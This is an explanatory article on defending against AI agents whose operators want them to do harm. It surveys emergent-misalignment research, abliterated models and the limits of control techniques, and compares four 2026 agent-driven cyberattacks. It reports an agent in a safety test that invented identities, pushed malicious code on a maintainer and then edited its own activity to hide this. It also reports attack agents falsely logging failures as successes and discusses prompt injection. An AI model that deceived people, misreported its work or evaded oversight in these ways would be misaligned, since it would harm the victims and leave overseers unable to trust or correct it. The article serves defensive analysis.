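# Defending against autonomous AI agents whose operators want them to do harm

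## What changes when the operator wants the agent to do harm?

An AI agent is a language model inside a software loop that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps with little human direction. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the agent framework, runs the web searches or programs that some of the text calls for, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats. The agent's operator is the person or group that sets it up and chooses its goal, instructions and tools. Most operators want ordinary work done, but a hostile operator wants the agent to cause harm. Most AI safety research fits this case badly because it developed around the worry that an AI system will do something its operator does not want.

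Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. A company that runs a model for customers this way is called an inference provider. Other developers publish the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was being downloaded over 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months. An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own machines has a self-hosted agent, and no inference provider sees its requests.

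A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text, then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples that show the desired behaviour. In refusal training, these examples show the model declining harmful requests. But anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model again, and malicious fine-tuning uses the same process to remove the refusals or add harmful skills. Some people edit the parameters directly until the model stops refusing, and users call the result an abliterated model. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

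### Accident, hijack and intent

An agent can do harm because of an accident, because an outsider hijacked it, or because its operator wanted it to.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, encountered accidental misbehavior in 2026 while testing agents on a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access on and the developers' cyber-safety filters off. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen of them came from Anthropic's model Mythos 5. A Mythos agent looked up the people who maintain a real open-source software project, invented online identities and pressed one maintainer to accept malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone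 came to harm. Some of the prompts contained configuration errors, so the accident involved human mistakes as well as the model's conduct, but nobody at the institute wanted the agents to do any of this.

Hijacking often works through prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the agent that reads it follows them as if they came from its operator. Developers got better at training models to resist this during 2025, but the second update that year to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that sophisticated attackers still succeeded about half the time when they had 10 attempts. Accidents and hijacking can also overlap. In the British test, some of the stray agents planted their own hidden instructions, intended to manipulate other AI coding systems.

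A maintainer who receives malicious code under a false name cannot tell whether a test went wrong, a stranger took over somebody's assistant, or an operator ordered the attack. After an accident or a hijack, the operator has the logs, the passwords and the off switch, and good reason to use them to help. The British institute, for example, declared a security incident itself after its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. When the operator is hostile, the attacker has the logs and the off switch. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind such events: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She considers people who deliberately equip capable agents to do harm the more immediate danger.

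Standard risk classifications only partly cover an operator who wants the agent to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, sorts risks partly by who has bad intent, which is the user in misuse, the AI system in misalignment, and nobody in a mistake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates malicious use from malfunctions. But Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. This assumes that the developer still has some say, whereas an operator who has downloaded and retrained a model is in effect its latest developer.

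A hostile operator's agent also does not have to be out of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a definition of loss of control in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that faithfully serves a criminal does not meet that definition, because the criminal controls it. Alignment, in the narrow sense of doing what the operator intends, even makes the agent more useful to the criminal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse for this kind of reason, although they think that approaches without this side effect are possible in principle.

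### How an operator sets a harmful goal

The simplest way to give an agent a harmful goal is to write it in the agent's instructions. The operator can describe a character and list its aims there, then use the agent framework to give the agent tools, memory and permission to continue without asking. An operator who has the model's weights can also retrain it so that the harmful tendency no longer depends on the instructions.

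ChaosGPT, an early and rather theatrical example, needed only instructions and a framework. An anonymous YouTuber built it, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (12 April 2023). It was a modified version of Auto-GPT, an early agent framework, and ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the agent could browse the web, read and save files, execute code and exchange messages with other GPT agents. The operator told it to act as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" whose goals included destroying humanity, dominating the world and becoming immortal. The operator also switched on "continuous mode", which kept the program running by itself, despite a warning that the setting was potentially dangerous.

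The agent achieved little. It searched Google for the most destructive weapon ever built, found the Tsar bomb of 1961, planned to gain power by manipulating people within the law, and began posting on Twitter. The model wasn't capable enough to do more. But the operator had already done everything a hostile operator needs to do, without changing any weights, and a far more capable model can be run in the same kind of loop today.

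ChaosGPT also reached GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official interface, so OpenAI could have cut off its access. When an operator self-hosts an agent, no outside company controls access to the model. Closed models don't guarantee protection either. In a July 2026 letter defending open weights, 235 companies argued that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail" (quoted in Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

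Retraining can change a model's behavior more than a prompt can, but its effects are less predictable. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and tested how far it extends. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and paired them with answers that were correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on each set, they asked each resulting model 44 test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers for malicious intent or the promotion of illegal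 or unethical acts, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

Fine-tuning on every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had refusal training. That version scored 7% on their misalignment measure before fine-tuning, because of a few narrow problem areas, and ended up about as misaligned as its safety-trained counterpart, so refusal training had given no meaningful protection against the shift. OpenAI's o3-mini also became misaligned under reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer, when the score rewarded bad advice.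 In that experiment, the version without safety training ended up more misaligned.

Fine-tuning a model on bad car advice can lead it to bring up robbing banks because the fine-tuning seems to activate a character the model had already learned from its original training data. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity down into separate features. Several of the features that had grown stronger corresponded to disreputable characters. Strengthening the most influential one, a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

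Later work supports that account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for the material behind those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, showed that a model can learn to be misaligned in just one area, but only if training adds a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs. Without that penalty, training produces general misalignment, which fits the examples better and is more resistant to disturbance.

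*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the shift as broad but uneven across test questions. Wang and colleagues saw no broad misalignment after training that rewarded cheating on real coding tasks, although deception and sabotage of oversight did increase. Most of these measurements cover answers in a conversation rather than an agent's actions. The one relevant result on agents is discouraging. In a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, cited in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), standard alignment training restored good behaviour on chat-like prompts, but the misalignment persisted on agentic tasks.

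This only partly helps a hostile operator. Training on a few thousand examples can make a model broadly malicious, so the operator doesn't have to specify each kind of harm. But the resulting model acts something like a stock villain. Its behaviour varies from question to question, and it may well give the operator bad advice too. Someone who wants to run a reliable fraud would probably do better with a competent model that doesn't refuse.

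### Which safety techniques need a willing operator

Wang and colleagues also found that further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to completely suppress the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code. But only someone who controls the weights can do this, and most of the field's other tools have the same limitation.

Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against a misaligned system. The developer tries to train it well, and in case that fails, the organisation that runs it treats it as an untrusted insider, monitoring its actions and restricting its access. The insider model comes from corporate security, and it assumes that an employee may be disloyal but the company is sound. That assumption fails when the operator is hostile. The table shows how this affects the main families of technique.

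| Technique | What it involves | Does it need the operator's cooperation? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training, including refusal training | The developer trains the model towards acceptable goals and away from harmful requests | Not on a closed model; yes on open weights | Anyone who holds the weights can train the model again |
| Oversight by the deployer | Staff or software check the agent's inputs, outputs and actions, and block risky steps | Yes, unless an inference provider does the checking | A hostile operator can switch off the checks and approves of the harm |
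| Evaluations before deployment | Testers measure dangerous capabilities and try to break the safeguards | Not for the developer's own tests; yes for a modified copy | An operator who retrains a model has no reason to test it for safety or publish the results |
| Interpretability | Researchers examine the model's internal activity for signs of deception or malice | Not before release or at a provider; yes on a self-hosted agent | The method needs access to the model as it runs |
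| Sandboxing | The agent runs in a closed environment with few permissions | Yes | The operator chooses the environment and wants the agent to reach its target |
| Shutdown | Someone stops the agent or withdraws the model | Yes on a self-hosted agent, unless its host steps in | The operator holds the switch, and nobody can recall downloaded copies |

The clearest difference between closed and open models is that a developer can withdraw a closed one. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not take back from the people who already have it.

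Evaluation keeps more of its value than the other techniques because the developer can finish it before any operator gets the model. But it has to cover more than the model as released, since testing that version only measures its behavior with safeguards on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models that include the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning.

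Shah and colleagues have a separate plan for misuse by humans, which includes refusal training, monitoring of users, access limited to vetted customers, and security against theft of the weights. These measures all depend on the developer keeping the weights to itself. Only their last group of measures, which they call societal readiness, works regardless of what the attacker is running. Their example is rapidly patching weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

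### Is loss of control mainly a laboratory problem?

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, posted in 2025 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, criticizes the field as a whole for this gap. It observes that nearly all research on controlling AI assumes an operator who takes at least basic precautions. The post accepts that assumption for governments and leading laboratories, even in an arms race, because they have the money and the motive to keep control of their own systems. People who build on open models elsewhere may have neither. The post concludes that loss of control in open models is at least as serious as loss of control inside laboratories and far harder to prevent, and that no workable plan exists for preventing it.

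DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model close to the leading edge when it appeared in January 2025, failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts in an outside test. ChaosGPT had already shown that someone will try to use an agent to do harm. The writer expects that every possible use of AI agents, however destructive, "will be attempted at least once, by someone".

Most of the researchers the writer questioned in August 2024 were much less worried. The writer calls their position "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem". On this view, dangerous behaviour will appear first in the laboratories, because they have the most capable models. The laboratories will then stop publishing weights, or governments will make them stop, before open models reach the same level. The writer disputes each step. Laboratories have become secretive and might not report what they see. Researchers have no agreed standard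 for what counts as a serious warning. If even one developer kept publishing weights, the others' restraint would be undone. Lawmakers have not committed to stepping in, and a worldwide restriction would be very hard to enforce.

Much depends on how long the laboratories' lead is and what they can do with it. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the lead at about six months and considers that useful because, if the closed models are aligned, their developers have half a year to warn everyone and prepare. A commenter on the 2025 post doubts that the lead at release is the right measure, because people can draw new abilities out of old weights. Meta published Llama-3-405B in July 2024, before the technique for turning it into a step-by-step reasoning model was available. By February 2025, about 1,000 training examples were enough to do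 this. Another commenter notes that open weights do not come with the computing power to run them, which would hold back an operator who wants thousands of agents but not one who wants a single set of instructions for a weapon.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has defended a stronger version of the laboratory view, though he says he is not confident of it. He expects that by the time a dangerous open model appears, far more powerful closed systems will be at work throughout the economy and the military, and would probably discover a terrorist group that used the open model. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 reply by the same writer as the 2025 post, objects that this protection would amount to worldwide surveillance. It also argues that the timing is wrong, because models that could help with biological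 weapons are already emerging and the protective superintelligences are not here yet.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that develops methods for controlling untrusted AI systems, gives the most direct reply in a comment under the original post. His research produces techniques for developers, so it necessarily assumes a developer who wants to use them, but this doesn't imply that he expects every developer to be careful. He also thinks the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have aligned or controlled models, even while others run misaligned systems without safeguards. The aligned or controlled models can defend against attacks from the others and compete with them for resources and in research.

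Shlegeris first concedes that control techniques were never meant for an operator who will not use them. His second point is that these techniques still help indirectly by making the defenders' own AI trustworthy enough to deploy, whether against a hostile operator's agent or a misaligned one. But this argument is about the overall balance of power. It gives little reason to expect protection for a hospital or a small software project that has no such AI, or against a kind of attack that needs to succeed only once.

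The dispute also conflates two dangers that Astral Codex Ten distinguishes. The blog post treats an AI takeover through open weights as a limited threat because of the laboratories' lead, and calls human misuse "more troubling". That seems right, because the laboratory view concerns where misaligned behaviour will first appear by itself, and a hostile operator doesn't wait for it to appear. The laboratories' lead shows what agents will soon be able to do, but not who will tell them to do it. Bengio and colleagues already report criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in cyber operations.

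### Where a defender can still act

If the operator will not cooperate, protection has to come from something another party controls, and there are five such things. The earliest is the model's weights, which the developer controls until it publishes them and cannot take back afterward. Before publication, the developer can decide what the model learns, try to make harmful retraining expensive, or choose not to publish.

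The next safeguard is the inference provider, which sees the agent's requests and can refuse them or close the account, as OpenAI could have done with ChaosGPT. A hostile operator can avoid this by self-hosting the model, but the agent still needs computing power, and a company that rents it to the operator can cut off access. How much this helps depends on the model's size and the number of agents.

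An agent that opens accounts, spends money or writes to strangers also has to present an identity. That identity gives defenders a fourth place to act, because platforms can ask who is behind the agent and investigators can try to link its behaviour to a person.

The last is the target. A bank, hospital or software project can patch its systems, watch for intruders and reject suspicious requests without knowing which model is behind them or what the operator wants. The maintainer did this by rejecting the Mythos agent's code.

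## What have hostile operators done with autonomous agents so far?

ChaosGPT failed in 2023 because its model was too weak to do any damage. By 2026 much better models were easy to get, and security companies began to publish accounts of people who had used these models to build their own agents for breaking into computers. Four of these accounts are detailed enough to compare. One operator in Taiwan used a dozen agents to target hundreds of organisations. Another, with suspected links to China, sent agents into Taiwanese government systems for four days. A third used an agent to look for targets but got better results by hand. The fourth, whom nobody has publicly identified, used an agent that encrypted a company's data for ransom and apparently lost the decryption key.

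### BOSSAI

The BOSSAI case is the closest thing yet to a direct test of what happens when an operator wants to do harm and the models refuse. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November 2026, describes a system of 12 AI agents that a single operator aimed at hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The targets included emergency services, banks, universities, military systems, online shops and gambling sites. Acronis found no aim beyond getting into as many as possible, presumably for money.

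The researchers had come across the operator's own server. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), it looked at first like a badly configured development machine. It held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history, hacking tools and data from victims. These files gave investigators an unusually complete view of the attack from the attacker's side.

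The researchers observed the system for 12 days and found nine of the 12 agents active (Radar Digital, *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI*, 2026). The agents' jobs were managing infrastructure, scanning, writing reports and exploiting weaknesses (Lagonsin, *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks*, 2026). The agents did not exchange messages, so the operator copied one agent's output and pasted it into another, although Acronis calls the system a mesh and describes the agents as working together.

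Commercial models helped the operator build the infrastructure, but they resisted whenever he asked them to find or exploit a weakness in somebody's system. Several required proof that the work was legal and refused when he could not provide it. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and their replies included lectures on cyber law. He fell back on running abliterated models himself, which are modified to suppress refusals, and almost all of the attacking agents used these.

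Acronis found the substitute models less effective than the commercial ones and short of computing resources. They produced a lot of output with many mistakes. The operator received a report of a nonexistent critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre, and some agents recorded failed attacks as successes. The operator had also told the agents not to bother him, and they classified some targets he might well have wanted, including a Honduran military base, as out of scope and skipped them.

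Scope is a term from legitimate security testing, where client and tester agree in advance which systems the tester may touch. The agents may have got the idea of scope from the open-source testing platforms that the operator had partly built on. Acronis blames excessive autonomy, and nothing in its account suggests that the agents had moral objections to targeting military bases.

Even so, the agents collected data from, or got into, about 10 organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. In Thailand they identified 489 potential targets at 45 institutions and collected data from three universities. The most serious confirmed harm was to emergency services in Taiwan. The agents took dispatch records covering seven Taipei districts from a system behind 119, the number for fire and ambulance services. They also got into at least 18 database tables at a company that supplies dispatch technology,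 and found a Taipei fire department platform that let anyone view patient data from 2018, including heart readings and ambulance video, without a login. Acronis's summary mentions the theft of medical data, but The Hacker News points out that Acronis's detailed account of this platform establishes only that the records were exposed.

The motive became clearer twelve days after the report. *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊* (詹, 2026), a story for Taiwan's public broadcaster PTS, traces the police case to a quarrel in September between an undertaker and a bereaved family. Police searched the undertaker and arrested him over a drug cartridge. Prosecutors in Taoyuan then discovered that he had no registered funeral business and had falsely claimed that the authorities had sent him. Further inquiries led them to a funeral businessman and three alleged hackers. They suspect the group of stealing dispatch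 data on cardiac arrests since April 2026 and selling it to undertakers, who could then reach the family just after a death. A court detained the businessman and two of the alleged hackers, and the third is out on bail. The dispatch records that Acronis describes gave the time, type and street-level location of each incident, which would help an undertaker get there quickly.

Taiwan's Investigation Bureau identified the attack system as BOSSAI and said the suspects had set it up through rented servers abroad, according to 張 (2026) in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體 桃園消防局：已調整安全機制*. On 12 and 13 November, its officers searched homes in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan. This case is better corroborated than the other three, because two separate investigations, one prompted by a quarrel over a funeral and the other by an exposed server, seem to have found the same operation. The investigations may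 not be fully independent, because the searches came a week after Acronis had published.

The two accounts don't fully match. Acronis is highly confident that it was watching one person in Hualien City, while the bureau names three hackers. Acronis saw no confirmed access to the national fire agency's login portal, but the prosecutors allege theft from that agency's systems. The differences may be because one member of a group ran the server, and because Acronis watched for only 12 days of a campaign that began in April. Radar Digital cautions that nothing published so far ties the three suspects to every attack in the Acronis report, and no court has convicted anyone.

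### Four days in Taiwanese government systems

The intrusion of July 2026 was the most ambitious of the four. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes it, drawing on an analysis by another security company, Dream Security. Between 1 and 4 July, an operator sent agents against Taiwan's government in 12 waves. Starting from one government portal, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and extracted more than 2,564 personnel records. The operation then expanded to the nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, suppliers of government IT and a government email system. Tenable writes that the operation "reached" these targets, which leaves it unclear how far inside the agents got.

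The operator had combined two open-source agent frameworks, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, and added decision-making software that could coordinate up to eight sub-agents at a time. It is unclear from Tenable's account which model the agents ran on. The agents chose which systems to map, which published techniques to try and when to move on to a new sector. They found the documentation for the national login system without anyone pointing them to it, then downloaded sample code and reviewed it for flaws, but this produced nothing usable. The breaches came instead from weak passwords and badly configured systems.

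Amir Becker, Dream Security's chief strategy officer, called this degree of autonomy unprecedented in an attack on a government. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, described the attack as "near-autonomous rather than completely independent", and Tenable agrees. People selected the targets, set the objectives, assembled the framework and reportedly got around the underlying model's safeguards.

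Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack itself on 13 August, after a story in the Financial Times, saying that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July (Focus Taiwan, *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, 2026). The ministry also said that the agencies had handled the attacks successfully (Blanchard and Satter, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, Reuters, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the loss of 85 accounts, unless the ministry meant that the agencies had contained the damage.

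The figures and most of the case for a Chinese operator come from a 160-megabyte archive of the operator's material. Dream Security is the only company to have published an analysis of it. The internal messages were in the simplified characters used in mainland China, while the stolen data was in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, and the choice of targets fits known Chinese intelligence interests. Tenable considers a contractor close to the state, or a patriotic hacker, the most likely culprit, with state sponsorship a close second. It also considered whether somebody had planted the clues.

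### An operator who did better by hand

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on an operator who goes by knaithe or KnYuan. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) dates the report to 30 July 2026. Unit 42 places the operator in Zhuhai, China, and describes an opportunist who breaks into whatever is open. The agent ran in Hermes Agent and received instructions through the messaging app Telegram. It used a DeepSeek model through the company's own hosted service, although DeepSeek also publishes weights.

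Unit 42 recovered the log of one session from May 2026 and found no human input in it after the first task. The agent first targeted a tool for building AI applications. It located 84 installations and tried to break in, but failed because the attack depended on settings that the targets did not have. The agent then dismissed the product as a waste of effort, compared 10 families of software and chose a workflow product with about 647,000 installations worldwide, about 25,000 of them in China. It sampled about 100 of the Chinese installations, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions, but a login requirement stopped it. The log ends after the agent scanned more than 50 others without finding a way in.

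The operator had more success attacking directly with conventional tools, extracting data from three organisations, running commands on 11 other systems, and returning to a government body in Malaysia over several days. The full damage may be larger, because Unit 42 also found traces of a mass attack on an unknown number of machines. The operator had deleted the list of those machines.

Unit 42 concludes that autonomous attacks are already workable and that these failed only narrowly, since they would have succeeded against targets with weaker settings. That is partly fair, since nobody steered the agent and it dropped a bad approach for a more promising one. The team also says it did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes, which seems generous for a search that probed about 40 addresses and got into none of them.

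The agent did serious damage to its own operator, knaithe. When knaithe sent it a command over Telegram, the agent started a file server in knaithe's home directory, which exposed access keys, attack scripts, target lists and the agent's session logs to the internet. The researchers got nearly everything they know about the case from this mistake. Knaithe had been careful elsewhere, emptying directories after use and switching off another AI tool's logs.

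OpenAI has corroborated a small part of this, and Unit 42 is the only source for the rest. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. Before the researchers got in touch, it had also disabled an account that it believes belonged to the campaign.

### JADEPUFFER

Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware operation that a language model drove from beginning to end. The title is Sysdig's name for the attacker. The agent got into one server, searched it for passwords and keys, and used it to attack the real target, another organisation's production database. It issued more than 600 separate pieces of code during the operation.

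The agent adapted quickly when it could not log in to an administrator account it had created. Within 31 seconds of the failed login, it had tested two possible explanations, deleted the account and issued code to rebuild it differently. It logged in 11 seconds later. Clark argues that a person would need much longer to read the error, find the cause and write the correction. The code was also full of comments explaining why each step was worth taking. Language models habitually write such comments, though people rarely include them in throwaway commands. The agent also acted on text at the target in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

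This is good evidence that a language model wrote the code and corrected it as it went, but weaker evidence that no person was involved. The agent connected to the database with an administrator's password. Sysdig never saw the agent find that password and does not know where it came from, so a person may have supplied it.

The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It generated a random key, displayed it once and did not save or send it, so Clark concludes that the victim could not get the data back even by paying. But the agent could evidently read the output of its own code, so a copy of the key may survive in its logs, if anyone kept them. The agent then deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, the data was already backed up on another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of that.

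The payment address matches an example that appears throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, but it is also a live wallet, and about 46 bitcoin have passed through it. Either the model reproduced the address from its training data and asked the victim to pay a stranger, or the operator controls the wallet. Clark can't tell which, because Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions or configuration. For the same reason, outsiders can't tell which model or framework the agent used, or whether a provider was serving the model.

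Sysdig saw the attack because the agent's code passed through the first server, which the company was recording. Clark mentions text planted there for an intruder to read, which suggests the server was a decoy. No other investigator has published independent evidence. Sysdig has since reported that the same attacker returned with ransomware built to destroy AI models.

### How much the agents added

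| | BOSSAI | Taiwanese government | knaithe | JADEPUFFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Access to as many organisations as possible; prosecutors allege the sale of dispatch data to undertakers | Probably intelligence on government and energy | Opportunistic break-ins | Extortion |
| Model and where it ran | Abliterated models under the operator's control; commercial models for infrastructure only | Unclear | DeepSeek, on the company's own service | Unknown |
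| Framework | Several, including open-source security-testing platforms | Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, with added decision software | Hermes Agent | Unknown |
| What the agents did alone | Scanned, selected and attacked targets | Mapped systems, took over accounts, moved to new sectors | Chose software to attack, found targets, tried to break in | Stole passwords, corrected errors, encrypted and deleted data |
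| What the human did | Built the system and carried results between agents | Chose targets and objectives, assembled the framework | Set the first task; ran the successful attacks | Unknown; may have supplied a password |
| Confirmed damage | Data or access at about 10 organisations | 85 accounts and over 2,564 personnel records, by one company's count | Data from 3 organisations and commands run on 11 systems, all by hand | 1,342 items encrypted, databases deleted |
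| What went wrong | Refusals, false findings, missed targets | A code review that led nowhere | Every autonomous break-in failed; the agent exposed its operator | The key apparently lost; possibly the wrong payment address |
| How it came to light | Exposed server; separately, a police inquiry | Archive of the operator's files | File server that the agent opened | Attack on a server that a security company was recording |
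| Corroboration | One company, partly supported by Taiwanese investigators | The ministry confirms the attack; one company supplies the figures | One company, with a detail from OpenAI | One company |

The BOSSAI agents ran on the weakest models identified in these cases, yet they had some success against about 10 organisations. Knaithe's agent, which used a hosted DeepSeek model, had none. The most likely explanation is that the BOSSAI operator tried hundreds of organisations, some of which were poorly secured, while knaithe's agent kept encountering systems that required a login.

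Tenable compared three of the cases, leaving out BOSSAI, which was not yet public. It found that the agents used familiar techniques, but worked faster, used more techniques at once and had less direction. It also found the three attackers strikingly similar in ability and attributed this to the free tools they shared, naming Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and DeepSeek. That explanation fits knaithe and partly fits the Taiwan operator. It can't be applied to JADEPUFFER, because nobody knows what JADEPUFFER was running.

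A later case from South Korea gives a rough idea of how much agents can speed up an attacker. In October 2026, Seoul police announced seven arrests over break-ins at about 90 organisations and the theft of more than 8.2 million personal records (何, 2026, *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*). The alleged leader had worked for a year with ordinary scanning tools. At the end of August he adopted an AI coding agent and an autonomous security-testing system called Artex. He broke into 60 companies in the next 44 days, which leaves about 30 break-ins for the whole year before.

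Other things may have changed over those weeks, and the count of break-ins comes from police who want the man convicted. He had studied art and sport and taught himself hacking from YouTube and blogs, but he had also spent about three years carrying out simulated attacks at a security company. Even allowing generously for all this, the jump is large, and it is the best available evidence that agents can multiply a competent criminal's output. But Knaithe was also competent and got nothing from the agent, so competence does not guarantee a benefit.

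### What refusals cost the operators

Refusals seriously hindered the BOSSAI operator. The better commercial models would not help with the attacks, the part of the work he cared about most, and he was left with false findings and an underpowered machine. They refused only the attacks themselves, though, and had already helped him build the system. Acronis does not know whether they would have kept refusing if he had lied to them more convincingly.

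Safeguards hindered Knaithe less, because the operator only had to choose another supplier. OpenAI refused some requests and closed an account, and Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the operator towards DeepSeek, the most permissive model available. In the Taiwanese government case, the safeguards reportedly failed and the operator kept using the same unidentified model. So refusals do hinder operators, but how much depends on the most permissive model they can get that is good enough for their purpose, and one careful company can't make that model stricter by itself.

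Hosting a model also does little to hinder a hostile operator unless the provider intervenes. Knaithe's agent sent its requests to DeepSeek's own machines, where the company could have stopped them, but the recovered session continued until it ran out of targets. The Chinese open-weight models that the BOSSAI operator tried were stricter. The models and requests differed, so the comparison can't be used to rank the companies.

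BOSSAI is the only one of the four cases in which the attacking agents are known to have run on self-hosted models, and it suggests that self-hosting is a serious handicap. It is less clear how much of that handicap will last, since a richer operator could run a much larger model. The agents in BOSSAI were limited by the operator's hardware, the size of model it could run, and any loss of quality from abliteration, which Acronis could not measure separately.

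Lawfare, a site on law and national security, has published the opposite assessment. It describes an attacker of doubtful skill who got good results from vague prompts to two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and argues that the same person could now automate as much with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on a local machine. This is a prediction, and the BOSSAI operator's experience is evidence against it. But if open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, as Casper and colleagues estimate, a disadvantage that open models showed in 2026 may be gone by the end of 2027.

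An operator may not need the hardware. In September 2026, a start-up called Abliteration AI began selling access to an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, a capable open-weight model, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). The company keeps the modified weights and runs the model for its customers, advertising it for offensive security work and for testing AI agents. Such a service could have spared the BOSSAI operator both the refusals and the shortage of computing power, but he would again have depended on a company for access to the model.

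### Do hostile operators control their own agents?

These agents have followed their operators' wishes only loosely. The BOSSAI agents skipped targets and reported successes that had not happened. Knaithe's agent published its operator's files. JADEPUFFER's agent seems to have discarded the only thing its operator had to sell. Only the agents in the Taiwanese government case appear to have done roughly what their operator wanted, and the public evidence for that case comes from a single analysis that focuses on what they achieved.

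Criminals therefore have an alignment problem of their own, which protects some people. The Honduran base escaped attention, and the agent that exposed knaithe helped defenders more than any safeguard did. But a badly controlled agent can also hurt its victims more than its operator intended. An extortionist who keeps the key has a reason to give the data back, but JADEPUFFER's victim had no key to buy, so the victim lost the data and the operator lost a payment.

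It is also easy to mistake a hostile operator's poor control of its agents for the absence of a hostile operator. Tenable groups these attacks with cases in which a laboratory's model escaped from a test, because it considers both to be cases of an AI system going beyond the boundaries its operators intended. That is mostly wrong for the attacks. The agents in the Taiwanese government case went where their operator wanted, crossing the victims' boundaries rather than the operator's.

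### The operators nobody caught

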